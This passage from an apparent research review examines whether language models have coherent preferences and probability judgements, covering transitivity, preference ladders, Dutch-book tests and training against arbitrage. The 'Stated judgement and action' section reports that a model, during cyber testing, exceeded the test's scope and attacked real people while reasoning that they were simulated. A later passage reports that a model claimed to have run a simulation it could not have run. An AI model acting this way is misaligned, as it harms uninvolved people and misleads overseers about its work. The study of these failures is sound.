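The study uses some of these names differently from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Completeness here measures whether a model follows the answer format, and continuity concerns gradual changes in return and risk, not gambles between good and bad outcomes. The study does not test the independence axiom, which Allais's gamblers violate. So it supports transitivity but does not show that the models satisfy all four axioms.

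The low reflexivity scores show that when two portfolios are identical, many models nearly always pick the one in the same position. As Buchanan and Foster point out, this costs the investor nothing, since she gets the same portfolio either way. But it could determine which one a model picks when two portfolios are almost equally attractive. The researchers removed this effect from the transitivity scores by averaging over both orders of presentation.

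Adding a clearly worse portfolio often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The lowest score, 0.122, corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. The models' rankings changed much less than the odds, so an extra option should matter mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

Each model also had a measurable attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe it with this formula:

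V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Two models can each be consistent and still invest a customer's money very differently if their values of β differ. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, values them at about 4.6 and 7.8 and should choose the riskier one. Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, values them at about 3.6 and −3.6 and should choose the safer one.

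### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new versions of an outcome. They took 100 of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and added three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. A ladder about a generator, for example, could run from a very poor one to an excellent one. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

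If a model sometimes prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should prefer a good generator to that outcome at least as often. The researchers counted the cases in which the win rate did not fall at any of the six steps up the ladder. The table shows the results for the models they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
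| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made every size of GPT-5.4 more consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full-sized model both with and without reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so comparisons like this do not isolate the effect of size.

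The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, as in win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90%. If a model's true win rate rose by ten points at each step and its answers varied independently, luck alone would cause a dip at any given step about a fifth of the time, and most of its ladders would fail. However, the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so luck should matter much less here. The models did well on looser measures. A curve that never falls fitted the win rates closely, and the trend was statistically significant in 77% of cases.

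The test is also lenient, because it counts an unchanging win rate as a pass. If a statement is so attractive that it beats all seven versions of the generator, the model passes without any evidence that the generator's quality affects its choices. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's high score, since its average win rates were nearly flat and it had fewer significant trends than any other model.

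The strongest evidence of incoherence comes from a separate test in which the models chose directly between two versions from the same ladder. They picked the better one 97% of the time on average, but did not reliably apply that preference when comparing the versions with other outcomes. So a model may prefer the good generator to the mediocre one, and the mediocre one to some other outcome, yet prefer that other outcome to the good generator.

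Ajayi and colleagues also found that consistency varied by topic. With reasoning off, it averaged 68% for life and species and 38% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, but these averages come from only four and three ladders, respectively, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

### One noisy ranking or several

Some of this inconsistency could still be noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models with publicly available weights. For each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items, in both orders and in four wordings. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

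Suppose a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every item. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far language models fell short of this rule and compared the result with what chance would produce. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases, and inconsistencies remained when they held the wording and order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

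They say that their test also rules out Thurstonian models, but this is true only if every item has the same variance, and Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 7.9. The model will choose A over B about 99% of the time but A over C only about 76% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the average utilities give a single ranking. A cycle like GPT-OSS's is stronger evidence, because no Thurstonian model, whatever its variances, would make all three of those choices more likely than not.

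Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Their formula for the chance of choosing i over j is:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

The model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. It then picks at random with probability αₖ and otherwise tends to choose the item with the higher score θ in that ranking. Combining these rankings can produce cycles, as majority voting did on Bales's company board. The researchers report that this mixture predicts new choices better than a single ranking does.

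They also estimated how many rankings each model effectively used. The number is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time. For the runaway car, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the estimate for Gemma 4 on the jokes was about 3.1, so a model can use one ranking for some choices and several for others.

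In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only one ranking, so switching between rankings cannot explain the inconsistencies. The models may instead have compared different features in different pairs, like the car buyer who looks at speed in one comparison and safety in the next.

A model can also use several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B effectively used 4.9 rankings of cities by population, a question with only one right answer. It may have been switching between ways of guessing, which could also raise its error-incoherence.

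### Whether a preferred reward improves the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted rankings to the choices of seven models in four areas: religions, countries, animal species and public policies. In the first three areas, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular group. The rankings were very orderly and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

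Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two resulting pieces without seeing the outcomes. The table shows how often they preferred the piece written for the top-third outcome, excluding ties.

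| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The plea for effort led the models to produce work the judges liked better. Part of the gain may have come from length, since the plea made the models write more and the judges tended to favour longer pieces, but the gain still rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best. The interval for rewards is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the effect of the plea.

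A model might have preferences that motivate it and still not respond to these rewards. If it thinks the competition is fictional, it will not expect better work to bring about the outcome, so even a perfect expected utility maximiser would have no reason to try harder. But models did worse work for the harmful causes, which were just as fictional. A model might also care about doing equally good work whoever benefits, just as a doctor may hope that her own country wins the World Cup and still treat rival fans with equal care. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work for those causes may reflect trained aversions and not the models' rankings.

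### Why a fitted utility function is not a motive

A judge at a dog show may rank fifty dogs with perfect consistency without caring which one wins. A utility function would describe her choices well, but it would not predict that she will feed the best dog or drive it to its next show. Her ranking would be a motive only if it also influenced what she did to bring about the outcomes she ranked highly.

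Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The predictions were better for larger models. This suggests that the models contain information about how they rank outcomes, and that the rankings are therefore more than a statistical summary. But a probe can also find information that has no effect on what a model does, just as the dog show judge could remember her ranking for years without acting on it.

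The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking holds when the question format changes, though the models were still choosing between outcomes rather than trying to bring one about.

The distinction matters most for the alarming values that forced choices have revealed. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. If this ranking were a motive, the model might work against Americans in many kinds of tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's results show no sign of that in writing and translation. But even if the ranking isn't a motive, it could do harm if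 a hospital asked the model which of two patients to treat first. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios are similar, because the choice itself decides where the money goes.

### Stated judgement and action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

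In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation and asked the model about the test's scope. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. While carrying out the task, it often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

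The statement and the action could be consistent, even though they look contradictory. "This would harm real people" is a claim about the world, and a coherent agent with bad priorities could believe it and attack anyway because it cares more about finishing the task.

The model might instead believe that the people are real when someone asks, and that they are simulated when it has a task to finish. Its beliefs would then be incoherent, at least if we count the model in both conversations as the same agent. The invalid reasons it gave for thinking that the people were simulated fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the model chose the action first and then found a justification for it.

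Either way, the model's answer to a direct question was a poor guide to what it did. This gap is more serious than the one Zhou and Ackerman found, because the model did something it had said would hurt people, whereas not working harder for a favourite cause shows only indifference to a reward.

### How the findings can all be true

Suppose a model values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, but the wording of a statement can shift its value by a few points. Two outcomes picked at random differ by about 33 points on average, so these shifts rarely change the model's choice, and its preferences contain few cycles. But neighbouring steps on a ladder might differ by only two points. If the mediocre generator is worth 50 and the good one should be worth 52, the wording could lower the good one's value to 49. Against an outcome worth 49.5, the model would then choose the mediocre generator but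 reject the good one. If it saw the two generators together, it would pick the better one, because they clearly differ only in quality.

A model like this would do well on Mazeika and colleagues' test but fail some of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders. But small shifts matter only when the competing outcomes have nearly the same value. They therefore explain Opus 4.6's failures on about a fifth of comparisons better than GPT-5.4's failures on more than half. For GPT-5.4, wording must have larger effects, or the model must weigh different considerations in different comparisons.

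A single ranking can also predict 94% of a model's choices and still be wrong as a complete account of them. With enough repeated choices, researchers can detect a pattern in the remaining 6%. They can ignore that pattern if they only want to predict the model's next choice, but not if they want to know whether it has one set of preferences.

These tests all compare a model's choices between outcomes with each other. They don't measure what a model will do to bring an outcome about, so a model could improve on all of them without its rankings having any more influence on its work. An agent trained to finish tasks could also pursue a goal steadily through a long task, yet give inconsistent answers when asked to rank kayaks and tax policies, because its training never tested those rankings.

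The studies also used different models. Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small ones, Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered without reasoning, and the preference studies did not include Mythos 5. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the models rather than the tests. To separate these effects, researchers would need to fit a ranking of outcomes for one capable agent, vary the wording and quality of the outcomes, and then give the agent long tasks in which its own actions determine which outcome occurs.

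## Evidence from the probability judgements of language models

Researchers who test a model's preferences have to decide which options count as the same. Tests of its credences are less open to dispute, because logic determines which combinations of probabilities for related events are coherent, regardless of the model's preferences or how the events turn out.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this fact to measure the incoherence of 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They chose 100 stock-days, each pairing one company's stock with one date in late 2025. For each, they gave the models the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the returns by their standard deviation and set out four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The models then estimated the probability that the next day's return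 would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. Four ranges allow 14 such questions, excluding the certain event and the impossible one. They asked each question in a separate session, as different users might.

### From three answers to a profit

Andrews and Sarkar treated the 14 answers as prices for bets and had a computer find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. They capped the total stakes at 1, since otherwise a trader could increase any profit just by betting more.

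In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A trader can therefore buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole:

Profit = (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0334 / 3 ≈ 0.0111

The trader keeps the 0.0111 whatever the return is. If the return falls between −1 and 1, she collects a third of a unit on one of the tickets she bought and owes the same amount on the one she sold. If it falls anywhere else, no ticket pays.

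The profit also measures how far the 14 answers are from coherence, because it equals the smallest amount *x* such that changing each answer by at most *x* can make them all coherent. Here, raising each part by about 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes the three answers add up.

The three answers are also very close to 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model had seen 60 past returns, so it may have counted how many fell in each range and miscounted by two. If so, this Dutch book results from a counting error rather than a deep conflict in the model's beliefs about the stock.

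### What makes the answers less coherent

The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than much newer and more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The researchers used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some of the differences may reflect how much the models reasoned before answering.

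Even GPT-OSS-120B was not fully coherent. A trader could make at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that. Random variation was not the main cause either, since 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts. A measure based on variation between attempts, like the one in *The Hot Mess of AI*, would therefore miss most of this incoherence.

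In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar added questions linking two stocks or two days, and this model's incoherence rose. Extra questions can never reduce the largest guaranteed profit, because the trader can ignore them, so some increase is unsurprising. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were related. In the more closely linked sets, some answers had to add up exactly to another answer. The average profit in those sets was higher by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

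Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. For example, the person asking might mention that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. The remarks that increased incoherence most were an expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling could cause incoherence by pulling the probabilities of both an event and its opposite toward 0.7. Suppose a model would otherwise give them 0.6 and 0.4, but moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. It now gives 0.61 and 0.43, and a trader who sells it half a ticket on each makes 0.02.

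Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but giving it a relevant news headline made it less coherent. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence.

### Coherence and accuracy

The more coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). One skill could produce both, so this does not show that a forecaster must be coherent to be accurate. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so a model that correctly counts past returns in each range will do about as well as can be expected. Its answers will also be coherent, because correct counts always add up. A model that counts badly will do worse on both measures.

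A coherent forecaster can also be very inaccurate, like the believer in astrology. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Incoherence, on the other hand, always reduces accuracy, though often by very little. The credences in rain and no rain were an example. If the guaranteed profit on 14 questions is L, moving to the nearest coherent answers guarantees an improvement in average squared error of between L²/14 and L². For Mistral's answers, the average profit makes this improvement at least 0.0028, a noticeable part of the 0.019 difference between the most and least accurate models. For GPT-OSS-120B's, it is at most 0.000004. A model's forecasts could therefore be excellent even if they were always slightly incoherent.

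The accuracy ranking also has a weakness, because some of the models may have seen the actual returns during training, which continued after the dates in question. A model that had memorised the outcomes would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent without being good at forecasting.

### Superhuman programs that contradict themselves

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), found that Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, sometimes rates equivalent positions differently. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling does not change who should win. But when the researchers did this to 200,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% (about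 180). Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Later work suggests that much of the inconsistency in such programs comes from stopping the search early. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Martin and colleagues of Stockfish, another superhuman program. With deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent than earlier tests had found. For every position, the inconsistencies disappeared beyond some search depth. This fits the view that agents accept some inconsistency to save computation.

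Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rotated 500 chess positions without pawns, and even the best model rated the two versions within three pawns' worth of each other only 10.6% of the time. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. On four other kinds of change, such as swapping the colours, the more consistent models were again mostly the more accurate ones. Of the top two models, however, GPT-5.1 was more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate.

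### Contradictions between conversations

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for conflicts between language models' forecasts about politics, business and other public events. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88% chance that it would not, for a total of 123%. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, even though the second outcome guarantees the first.

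The researchers tested three models in 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. The rules were that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, that a stricter condition should never be more likely than a looser one, and that rewording a question should not change the answer. When the researchers asked the questions in separate conversations, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini's rate of violations fell to 10% when all the questions came in one conversation, and Gemma 4 31B then broke a rule in only one scenario.

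The rate across conversations is partly due to Filbry and colleagues counting any deviation, however small, and using a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. One of the supposedly equivalent pairs is also doubtful. One question is whether courts will "block" some postal voting restrictions and the other is whether they will "strike down" those restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Neither point explains answers that give a 35% chance of a blockade and an 88% chance of no blockade.

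The good results within a conversation are easier to achieve than they look, because a model that can see it has just answered 35% needs only to subtract from 100. This shows that the model knows the rule, as Filbry and colleagues conclude, but not that it had a settled view of Taiwan before the first question. If each conversation is its own agent, as Goldstein holds, then neither forecaster is incoherent. But a company that used the model to set prices could still lose money, because a customer could open two conversations and bet against both.

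More computation helped the models revise their credences correctly. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from a measurement, and the correct probabilities for the two leading candidates were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, but got both right with reasoning. A harder version required a simulation. Without tools, Gemini described running a simulation it could not have run, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it gave 27%.

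### Why a perfect predictor of text can be exploited

Language models first learn to predict text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that even a model that does this perfectly can contradict itself between contexts.

Suppose half of the people who write about vitamin C believe that it prevents colds, and half deny it. The believers write 80% of the chatty posts, and the deniers write 80% of the formal ones. A perfect predictor would learn this pattern:

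1. After a chatty question, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, because a believer probably wrote the text.
2. After a formal question, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2.
3. A trader buys a $1 ticket on "yes" for 20 cents by asking formally, and sells one for 80 cents by asking chattily.
4. The two tickets cancel out, so the trader makes 60 cents whether or not vitamin C prevents colds.

In general, if the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the trader makes ρ on each pair of tickets, where ρ measures how strongly style correlates with opinion. More data or a larger model would not reduce this profit, because the predictor is already as accurate as possible. Each answer is also coherent on its own, since the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 in both styles.

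One objection is that the predictor is being reasonable, because style is evidence about who wrote something. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about vitamin C. This seems right, but it also means that the predictor has two correct beliefs about what different people write, and no inconsistent beliefs about vitamin C. The incoherence appears only when someone treats its predictions as its own opinion about colds.

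The theorem therefore weakens the claim that better training brings coherence, but does not refute it. A model that predicts text better is also better at imitating people who disagree with each other. However, developers also train chatbots to give correct answers, and a trader cannot exploit a model that gives the correct answer in every style. Contradictions should then remain mainly on questions the model cannot answer reliably. Dragonevskiy found a pattern like this in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using questions in Russian and English. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. On the heights of mountains and lengths of rivers, a trader's median profit from a pair of bets was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a possible 0.5.

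Training on outcomes may reduce incoherence for the same reason. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) cites a finding by Chandak and colleagues that rewarding a model for correct forecasts made its forecasts more consistent, even though the training did not reward consistency.

### Training against a trader

Andrews proposes rewarding it directly. A developer would generate a large number of related questions, compute how far a model's answers are from coherent, and penalise the distance during training. Nobody would need to know the right answers. The paper describes three penalties, each based on a representation theorem:

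- For credences, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book.
- For purchases on a budget, it is based on the consistency score from the experiment on Dutch adults.
- For investments with uncertain returns, it measures how far the choices are from fitting a single set of credences and a single utility function.

Because the theorems hold in both directions, a model with no penalty would pass every other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. This is an advantage over checking only a few rules, which doesn't show whether the answers satisfy the rest.

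It makes sense to test credences and choices separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5's choices in simple budget problems scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average, better than people's in comparable experiments. But when Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the probabilities of events and their opposites, the two answers added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 in 52.6% of cases.

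*Revealed Rationality* contains no experiments, but Dragonevskiy trained small models in much this way. During training, the model gave probabilities for a statement, its negation and the same statement in another format. A program then worked out the trader's best guaranteed profit, and training reduced this total:

Loss = task error + λ × profit + μ × (p − t)²

Here p is the model's probability for a statement, t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and λ and μ set the weight of each penalty. The last term was essential because without it, two of four runs became coherent but their probabilities stopped tracking the truth. A model can avoid every Dutch book by assigning 0.5 to every statement, or by being extremely confident in a consistent set of falsehoods.

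Dragonevskiy ran the training ten times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the last term included. The table compares the average results with those of ordinary training, which reduced only the task error.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Training against a trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats of one question | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
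| Profit from transitivity, which the trader never used | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Training against the trader greatly improved the model's coherence, including on a kind of question the trader had never used. It did not clearly improve ability, since the small differences in accuracy between it and ordinary training are within the variation from run to run. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy on facts by almost 28 percentage points, but it did not make the model any more coherent and made it worse on transitivity.

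The method was less reliable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Different weights on the penalties avoided this in four further runs. Dragonevskiy also warns against reading low profits in larger models as good judgement. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely confident on nearly every question, even though some questions were about fictional things. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to an invented claim and 0.01 to its negation is coherent, but it has no basis for either number.

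Coherent training data can also help a model predict people who are not coherent. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting sequences of numbers, on 50,000 simulated consumers whose purchases always fitted some utility function. When the model then predicted the choices of 154 real people in a budget experiment, its error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next five to fifteen choices, although only 20 of the people were fully consistent.

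This was a real gain in ability, but Aguiar and Kashaev did not test whether the model's own forecasts became more coherent. They also did not compare it with a model trained on inconsistent simulated consumers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how prices and budgets work, which the model could also have learned from inconsistent consumers.

Reducing one kind of inconsistency does not always reduce others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large conflicts between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but large conflicts between rewordings of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Dragonevskiy's results on transitivity suggest that training can generalise better than prompting.

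Someone looking for weaknesses may still find some that training has missed. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, had a well-known flaw that let opponents beat it by building a loop of stones, a threat that people can easily handle. Its developer then trained it on examples of the attack. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker used another version of the loop to win 56% of its games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.
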